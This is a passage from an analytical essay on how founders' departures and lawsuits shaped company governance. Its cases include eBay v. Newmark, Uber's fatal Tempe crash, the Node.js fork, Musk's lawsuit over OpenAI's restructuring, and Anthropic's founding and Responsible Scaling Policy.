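OpenAI and Anthropic later used the public benefit corporation, Delaware's version of what most other states call a benefit corporation. Penn State's textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations* lists eBay v. Newmark among the cases that led supporters to doubt whether ordinary corporations suited companies with a social mission.

Campaigners made use of the ruling. A co-founder of B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes benefit corporations, wrote about the case in Forbes twelve days after the decision. William Clark, a lawyer who drafted the early benefit corporation bills, also relied on it in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations* (Clark and Babson, 2012). The paper argued that the ruling showed directors could not abandon the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth, so companies with a mission needed a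 different legal form.

But the ruling cannot have started the movement. Maryland's governor signed the first benefit corporation law on 13 April 2010, and Vermont's followed on 19 May. Chandler decided the case on 9 September. Clark and B Lab had written the first draft of Maryland's law together, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland's Benefit Corporation* (2010). *HB 1009* (Weintraub, 2010), a briefing for Maryland legislators, listed nine other states, including Delaware, that were already considering similar laws.

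More plausibly, the ruling helped a campaign already under way. New Jersey, Virginia, Hawaii, California and New York all passed laws in 2011. Delaware followed on 17 July 2013, nearly three years after its own court's decision (Delaware News, *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation*, 2013). To explain why he had signed the law, Governor Markell (2013) pointed to good jobs, quality of life and the damage done by short-term thinking in the capital markets. Murray (2014), in *Social Enterprise Innovation*, cites a white paper co-written by Clark, according to which such laws aimed to meet demand from social entrepreneurs, widen the purpose of companies and make them more accountable. Campaigners would have had all these reasons without the eBay ruling. It gave them a memorable example, and perhaps a stronger argument in Delaware than elsewhere, but there is little evidence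 that it did more.

Craigslist's defences would have failed even if it had been a public benefit corporation. Its directors could have justified free listings as a proper purpose, which would have answered Chandler's broadest objection. But they would still have had to explain why they were punishing a shareholder, how the rights plan protected the listings, and why they had awarded themselves new shares.

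### Levandowski, Uber and the death in Tempe

Anthony Levandowski, an early leader of Google's self-driving car project, was impatient with its pace. In January 2016 he left and co-founded Otto to develop self-driving lorries. Uber bought Otto within months and put him in charge of its own self-driving research. Google had lost someone who wanted to go faster, whereas critics of AI laboratories worry that the more cautious people will leave.

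In February 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of taking thousands of confidential files. Uber fired him in May 2017 and settled the case in February 2018 by giving Waymo a stake in Uber then worth about $245 million. The dispute was about who owned the technology, and the settlement did not address how carefully Uber tested its cars.

On 18 March 2018, five weeks after the settlement, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Uber was relying on a human operator to step in if it failed. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, explained what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

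The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, that left about 110 metres. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard enough to prevent one, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

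The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber's self-driving group had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to prevent them from trusting the automation too much. It attributed all three failings to the group's "inadequate safety culture". The group also lacked staff with a background in safety management. The investigators also cited Herzberg's impairment by drugs, where she chose to cross and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

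The evidence does not support blaming Levandowski, who wanted speed, for Herzberg's death. He had been gone for ten months when she died, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither him nor the lawsuit. Uber had bought Otto because it already wanted to catch up with Google. Hiring him may have reinforced that haste, but dismissing him clearly did not give Uber's self-driving group an adequate safety culture.

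The death led Uber to change its practices in ways that the lawsuit had not. Uber made Volvo's braking and warning systems available during tests, and the NTSB agreed that this reduced the risk. Uber also changed its organisation and operations. It had little time to show how well these improvements worked before agreeing in December 2020 to sell the self-driving group to Aurora, another developer. The NTSB had meanwhile asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety self-assessments from every company testing such cars, a rule that would not depend on any one company's culture or survival.

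### Node.js

The Node.js dispute was over who should manage the software, which lets programmers run JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a web browser. Node.js was open-source, so anyone could copy and change the code, but the company Joyent owned the name and sponsored the project. By 2014 several leading contributors thought that releases were too slow and that Joyent had too much control. Joyent responded by setting up an advisory board that had no power to make decisions.

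In December 2014 the contributors copied the Node.js code and started their own version, or fork, called io.js. It published releases more often, and a committee of contributors made its technical decisions. In early 2015 Joyent and other companies announced an independent Node.js Foundation, and the io.js contributors agreed to join it. The two versions had merged by September 2015, under rules much like those of io.js.

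Of all these disputes, this one has the clearest link between leaving and reform. The contributors had asked for open governance before they left, practised it while they were away and obtained it as part of their return. Albert Hirschman's theory would predict this, because Joyent could see exactly what it had lost and what would bring it back. Contributors still run the project through a technical committee, even after the foundation merged into the larger OpenJS Foundation in 2019.

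The contributors could legally take a complete working copy of the product with them, at almost no cost. Researchers who leave an AI laboratory can't take its models or data centres, and taking confidential files can lead to prosecution, as it did for Levandowski.

### A founder with no vote

Chris Hughes co-founded Facebook and left in 2007. In May 2019 he published an essay in the New York Times arguing that Mark Zuckerberg, his former room-mate, had too much power and that the government should break up the company by reversing its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He also called for a new agency to regulate technology companies. He no longer held shares or any position at Facebook, so he could try to change the company only by persuading others.

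Facebook rejected the idea. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued to undo the same two purchases, but a federal judge ruled for the company, by then called Meta, in November 2025. The decision to sue is hard to credit to Hughes, because Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for the break-up of Facebook two months before his essay, and competition lawyers had been making the case for longer. His status as a founder drew more attention to the argument but gave him no means of changing the company, and Zuckerberg, who controlled most of the votes, did not have to answer him.

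### Why some promises lasted

WhatsApp allows the cleanest comparison because Facebook took on two promises from the same founders, Koum and Acton, and kept only the one about encryption. The promise to refuse advertisements cost Facebook more potential revenue as WhatsApp grew, and Facebook could drop it at any time. Encryption was easier to keep because Facebook could place advertisements in Status without reading private messages, and removing encryption would have provoked an outcry from users and security researchers. Koum and Acton cared about both promises, so the strength of their convictions cannot explain the different outcomes.

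Whether founders could keep their promises also depended on who controlled the company. Newmark and Buckmaster could keep most listings free without winning in court because they had never sold their majority. Acton, who no longer had control, gave up $850 million in protest but could not stop advertisements in Status. But a promise that depends on two majority shareholders lasts only until they die, sell or change their minds. Newmark and Buckmaster were right to worry about that, although the remedy they chose was unlawful. The Node.js contributors made a more durable arrangement by getting a foundation that no single company owned. This was possible partly because the companies using Node.js also benefited from shared control, so few had a reason to undo it.

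These cases are well known, and there may be many unreported ones in which a founder's objection was enough to keep a promise. Still, they are a reason to ask how much the people who can drop a promise lose by keeping it. A lab's promise to delay a dangerous model resembles WhatsApp's ban on advertising more than its encryption, because the lab loses more by waiting when the model is more valuable.

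## What did Elon Musk's departure and lawsuit change at OpenAI?

OpenAI was at first only a charity, which nobody could own. In 2017 its founders began planning a company that people could own, and they fell out over who would control it. Elon Musk left within months and sued in 2024. He lost, but the case made public many of the founders' emails and private notes, which are unusually good evidence of what they promised each other.

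### The 2017 fight over control

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Musk was open to a for-profit OpenAI at that point. Notes of a September 2017 call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk asking how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". His lawyers later told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but they left out his words about a B-corp or C-corp.

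According to OpenAI, the talks collapsed because Musk wanted most of the shares and full control. An email that Ilya Sutskever sent on 20 September 2017 supports this. In it, Sutskever treated control as a safety question. He warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

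Musk replied the same day that he was fed up. He said the others could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop paying until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the lawsuit, described these exchanges in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw publishes as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

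Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are the strongest evidence on Musk's side. After talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "We truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive.

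OpenAI's longer extracts show Brockman working out what to tell Musk. He thought they should say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. That supports OpenAI's reading of the remark about a lie, which is that Brockman was explaining why they should not make a promise. It does much less to explain away the remark about honesty. OpenAI maintains that nobody ever accepted Musk's terms, which included two more board seats for him and a period in which Brockman and Sutskever could not quit. But in January 2018, Brockman was still assuring Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Musk had some reason to feel misled, even if he never got the firm commitment he had demanded.

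### A lost donor and a lost veto

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that he had a conflict of interest with Tesla. It now adds that he had failed to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, thought OpenAI could not raise enough money, and preferred to build AGI at Tesla.

OpenAI published its Charter seven weeks later, on 9 April 2018. It made an unusual safety commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which recalls Sutskever's warning to Musk.

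There is little reason to credit Musk's exit for the Charter, since OpenAI said it had been refining the strategy behind it for two years. The Charter also weakened OpenAI's commitment to openness, which Musk cared about. OpenAI had begun as an open project, but it now expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

The capped-profit company followed in March 2019. OpenAI needed far more money than it would have taken to replace Musk's donations. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, besides paying the rent on OpenAI's offices. According to Brockman's notes, the organisation needed up to $150 million for 2018 alone, and the founders told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion. Musk could have given far more, but Brockman recorded Zilis saying that Musk was not going to put his personal money on the line. Musk kept paying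 rent after he resigned, and those later payments made up just under $10 million of his roughly $38 million in donations.

Losing Musk's veto probably mattered more to OpenAI than losing his money. Brockman had written that he could not see turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and OpenAI acknowledges that it expected Musk's departure to make it easier to find a structure for raising capital. Within weeks of Musk's resignation, Altman was sharing plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

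Musk's departure removed the person most able to block the plan, which is a small-scale version of the selection effect. But OpenAI might not have remained a pure nonprofit if he had stayed. He had been willing to accept a company under his own control, and later a merger with Tesla, so the most likely alternatives were also commercial.

The cap on investors' returns that OpenAI emphasised in its 2019 announcement was a fairly loose limit well before OpenAI abolished it. The ruling reproduced by FindLaw gives details that the public did not have. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Investors could collect more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about 26 times Musk's total contributions, and could receive up to $20 billion. Its $10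 billion investment in 2023 carried a cap of $60 billion that would rise by 20% a year from January 2025, more than doubling after four increases.

### What Musk asked the courts to do

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He eventually made 26 claims, and the court postponed nine of them, mostly about competition law, to a possible second phase. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two claims against OpenAI for the jury.

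The first claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends the recipient to be bound by that purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for whatever the hospital needs does not. Musk argued that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, sharing its technology publicly. OpenAI replied that his gifts had no such conditions.

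The second claim was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had used a charity's assets to build a hugely valuable business. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, the Associated Press reported.

Donors can rarely sue a charity over how it uses their gifts. Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity uses a gift can normally only stop giving. OpenAI also argued, in its request for judgment without a trial (OpenAI, 2025), that Musk had not made the cash donations himself because they had passed through donor-advised funds and another charity. Donor-advised funds take legal ownership of a donor's money and pass it on, usually following the donor's advice.

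Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to fill a professorship, which the donor had funded, on the agreed terms. She also thought that barring donors who gave through an intermediary from suing would leave many charitable trusts unenforced. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but other founders who donated to a lab can cite it to argue that they should be allowed to sue.

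The damages Musk sought far exceeded his donations to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) put the donations at around $45 million, but the court's itemised figure is about $38 million. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted up to $150 billion for OpenAI's foundation. His expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Using the court's figure, that is roughly $3,500 for every dollar donated.

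Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. He revised his demands only weeks before the trial, a move OpenAI called a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Winning would have changed who ran OpenAI and who held its wealth, but it would not by itself have created any rule about testing or releasing models.

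### The early rulings

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control the company. Musk had already asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop any such conversion until the court decided the case.

In March 2025, the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. She wrote that whether Musk's donations had created a trust was "a toss-up", so he had not shown that he was likely to win. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she offered an early trial because of the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. She also indicated that if the donations had created a trust, she would be inclined to block OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control, so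 OpenAI's plan was still at risk.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to support Musk's case with an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had used the structure to recruit staff who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Their account was evidence that the promise of nonprofit control had persuaded people other than Musk. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. In the same order, at the start of May, she allowed some of Musk's main claims to continue.

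### OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in control

On 5 May 2025, four days after that order, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation and replace capped returns with ordinary shares. Altman and board chairman Bret Taylor said the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

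In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The board dismissed him 21 months later, so the dismissal may have made the plan more urgent but did not cause it. OpenAI's leaders had been considering the idea for at least three years when they abandoned it.

In OpenAI (2026), a court filing on remedies, the company described the restructuring plan it disclosed in September 2025 as "substantially different" from the one Musk had tried to block. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because the change made his complaint look out of date, but the description is fair with regard to control.

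### The October 2025 terms on safety

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it. Delaware's Kathy Jennings published a list of conditions, and California's Rob Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI that covers many of the same points. Several of their terms were safety commitments that were not in OpenAI's May announcement.

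On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public good. Suppose a three-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw would cost $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count that loss as a reason to release the model now, but OpenAI's directors may not. Still, this rule limits the reasons directors can use more than the decisions they can make. They could still argue that a quick release serves humanity, and the rule applies only once they recognise a question as one of safety or security.

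The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which predates the restructuring, can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before release, or halt the release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is the most concrete of the terms because it lets the committee overrule decisions made under the company's safety framework. However, the committee isn't obliged to stop any release, and no outside standard defines when it should.

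The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the terms took effect. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and must receive the safety information its directors get. Without that access, the committee would have to rely on what managers chose to tell it.

The Foundation had a year from the restructuring to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. This is a modest requirement, since nearly everyone else can still serve on both boards.

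The company must share the nonprofit's mission and adopt the Charter's principles. This formally preserves the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, and it is hard to imagine the board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars deciding that one was.

OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. They can then object before a safeguard is removed, a chance the public rarely gets when a lab rewrites its own policy. In California, OpenAI also agreed to continue working to reduce the risks AI poses to teenagers.

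The two agreements gave officials more say over how OpenAI handles safety, but neither restored the cap on investors' returns.

### Lawsuit, officials or campaigners?

OpenAI faced pressure from Musk, the attorneys general and a public campaign in the same few months, so the timing of the reversal does not show which of them caused it.

The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to compromise. An early trial could have delayed the restructuring, and SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Musk had also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI rejected the bid and called it a "sham" in its counterclaims against him (OpenAI, 2025). The bid still made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth little, which may have helped the Foundation get a larger stake.

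But the October terms look little like what Musk had sued for. He wanted OpenAI to be open source and purely nonprofit, and the terms required neither. They did include a committee with the power to halt releases, which he had not asked for. The reversal also did not end his case. When OpenAI explained its decision in May, it did not mention him.

The attorneys general had more direct power. Both could have gone to court to block the restructuring without having to prove that a donor had attached conditions to a gift. Jennings had told Gonzalez Rogers in a brief months earlier that she was reviewing OpenAI's plans. Bonta's office refused to join Musk's case, and Musk attacked that decision in an April 2025 filing listed in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The refusal suggests that Bonta was conducting his own review rather than following Musk's lead.

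Pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, also explains why safety clauses appeared after May. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT use, including a teenager's suicide, and tied their concerns to the ongoing restructuring talks. The clauses followed seven weeks later. This is about the closest link between a demand and a change in the public evidence on the dispute.

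The campaigners' effect is harder to separate from the officials', because the campaigners worked by trying to influence the officials. More than 50 Californian charities and community groups asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In late April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the nonprofit from losing control. Within two weeks, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

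The final terms were closer to what the campaigners had asked for than to what Musk had. The nonprofit kept control, as the campaigners wanted, and the terms require the mission to take priority over profit, though only on questions of safety and security. OpenAI removed the profit caps despite their objections. Its reference to "civic leaders" may credit the campaigners, but it could equally mean the community groups OpenAI had been consulting about its charitable work.

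On this evidence, the attorneys general were the decisive influence, and the campaign probably affected what they asked for. Musk's lawsuit added risk and publicity, but OpenAI might well have made the same concessions without it, because Jennings and Bonta would still have had to review the plan. OpenAI would probably have had much less reason to accept the safety clauses if Musk had been its only opponent.

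### The trial and the appeal

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, six months after the restructuring had closed. Jurors heard about the 2017 talks, Brockman's notes and the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. They did not have to decide what this evidence showed, because the first question on their form was whether Musk had sued in time.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or should have known, about the harm. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates for that knowledge were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. He added Microsoft to the case later, and The American Bazaar gives 14 November 2021 as the cut-off for the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

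Musk argued that he did not understand how much OpenAI had changed until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. He said the change had been gradual and that Altman had reassured him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved.

OpenAI's evidence on timing was stronger. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message, but when the company was announced, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, 11 months before the earliest deadline, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

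On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the finding was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury did not decide whether he had done so, or whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

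The outcome shows how hard it is to time a lawsuit over a founding promise. A founder who sues at the first sign of drift may struggle to prove a breach. In 2019, for example, OpenAI could have pointed to the nonprofit's continuing control. But if the founder waits until the change is unmistakable, the deadline for suing may have passed. Both problems benefit a laboratory that weakens a promise in small steps, whether or not it planned to do so.

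Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict "a calendar technicality" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would make an appeal difficult. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing in late May for both the appeal and the possible second phase on competition law.

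No ruling on the appeal had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI says on its website that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. It doesn't name the court, but it probably means that the trial judge adopted the jury's finding. An appeal brief from August 2026 belongs to a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of acquiring its trade secrets by poaching engineers (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

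### Subpoenas to OpenAI's other critics

The lawsuit also let OpenAI demand documents from groups that had nothing to do with Musk's business. Each side in a federal lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it or its restructuring, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation.

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena in August 2025. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, which Encode was promoting. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

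Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding groups that sided with a competitor in court. The question was legitimate in some cases, such as that of the Future of Life Institute, another recipient, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them, and messages about a state bill had little to do with whether Musk's donations had created a trust.

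Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that he might be risking his career by doing so. His protest is a rare example of an OpenAI employee objecting publicly without leaving. For a small charity, even a subpoena that it successfully resists can mean legal bills and weeks of lost work. Some of the subpoenaed groups had pressed the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control, so Musk's lawsuit may have weakened a campaign that was achieving more than he was.

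### What became public

Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably never have read Brockman's notes or learned that in 2022 OpenAI's leaders had discussed removing the nonprofit from control. They would have known that OpenAI capped its investors' returns, but perhaps not that the total exceeded $250 billion. The documents also showed that Musk had considered a for-profit OpenAI himself and had wanted to run it, which makes him less credible when he argues that it had to remain a charity.

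These disclosures came too late to affect the main decisions. Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's notes in her January 2026 ruling, nearly three months after Jennings and Bonta had let the restructuring go ahead. The two attorneys general can still use the documents if OpenAI asks to change its governance again. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the Foundation works under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI had accepted their conditions seven months earlier.

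## Did the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff raise safety standards?

Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him at the end of 2020 hoped to change the industry by building a competitor, Anthropic, with stricter rules that other laboratories would copy. Other laboratories did adopt similar rules, but it is less certain that they did so because of Anthropic, or that the rules were worth the extra competition.

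### Why they left

OpenAI's December 2020 announcement of Amodei's departure gave no hint of a quarrel. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. Sam Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them, and Amodei told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

Amodei has since been blunter about OpenAI's leadership. In a 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said his group had realised in 2019 and 2020 that models would keep improving with more computing power and data. They concluded that anyone building such powerful technology had to take great care, but "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". In a June 2026 interview reported by Business Today (2026), he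 said there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

Dario Amodei's accounts of why he left OpenAI do not quite match. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* lists his belief in scaling, the idea that larger models work better, among the main reasons. But in the 2025 talk he said that OpenAI's leaders generally shared that belief. The second account is more credible, because OpenAI had given his GPT-3 project 50% to 60% of its computing power, according to Big Technology (2025). His sister Daniela Amodei gives a gentler explanation, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the group was "running towards something versus running away from something".

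A Wall Street Journal investigation republished by To Vima adds power, credit and personal dislike to the reasons for the departures. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei and his sister kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2019 Amodei asked for and got a promotion, with a promise of publicity equal to Brockman's and Sutskever's. When Altman tried to keep him in late 2020, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

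Amodei had a strong position at OpenAI, and his threat to leave was credible. Yet the concessions he won were about rank and reporting lines, and none of these accounts identifies a particular safety rule that he demanded as a condition of staying. Big Technology reports that some colleagues thought he was using safety to gain control of the company. Concern for safety and desire for control are hard to separate here, because Amodei ran the training of models but other people decided when to release them, so he would have needed more power to make releases more cautious.

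Documents from the time support Amodei's complaint about trust better than his complaint about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which Amodei, Sutskever and others alleged a long series of deceptions by Altman. Another memo, from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI, is closer to a founding plan. It distinguished companies that sell products from companies that do safety research and deal with AI's dangers, and it recommended a mixture of 25% market and 75% public good.

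The departures produced no new safety commitment at OpenAI. Altman said the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger." As nearly a dozen people who had argued with the leadership were leaving, he made safety a key part of Mira Murati's new job, which also covered products and partnerships. The same executive would therefore be responsible for both launching products and making them safe.

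### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's main attempt to set an example was its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place before going further if a model became capable of something dangerous.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or act on their own to a limited degree. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of a model that let an unskilled person do weapons work that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. He thought this could raise the number of people capable of such harm from tens of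 thousands to tens of millions. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined.

Anthropic had to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew fourfold. It also had to test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. The tests had to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. For example, if the ability would appear at 600 units, the tests had to trigger a warning at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but it would be tested again by 396 units, well before it reached 600.

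Anthropic promised that if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training more powerful models and delay release until the safeguards were in place. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The promise made the policy more than a testing plan, because it specified what Anthropic would give up if the tests went badly. However, Anthropic's board could rewrite the promise, and a February 2026 version of the policy weakened it.

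The testing rules proved hard to follow exactly. Anthropic (2026) lists its shortfalls from the first year in the policy's version history. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have underestimated the model. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted it had no reliable way to predict such a margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But if nobody can measure the margin, the arithmetic above offers much less protection than it seems to.

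The policy did change Anthropic's own behaviour. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. In a review published with the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. However, in May 2025 it also narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

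### The race to the top

Amodei calls the wider plan a "race to the top". Competition usually tempts companies to cut corners, but if one laboratory adopts and advertises a safeguard, customers, staff and officials may ask why the others have not done the same. Anthropic hoped policies like its own would become voluntary standards and later the basis for laws.

Similar frameworks did follow:

- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought it down to medium, and would stop developing one that stayed critical.
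- **17 May 2024:** Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels" and the safeguards they might call for.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.
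- **February 2025:** Meta and xAI published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI did so in three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, and Meta and xAI took nearly seventeen. In its written review, Anthropic claims only that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar standards.

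### Anthropic, evaluators or summits?

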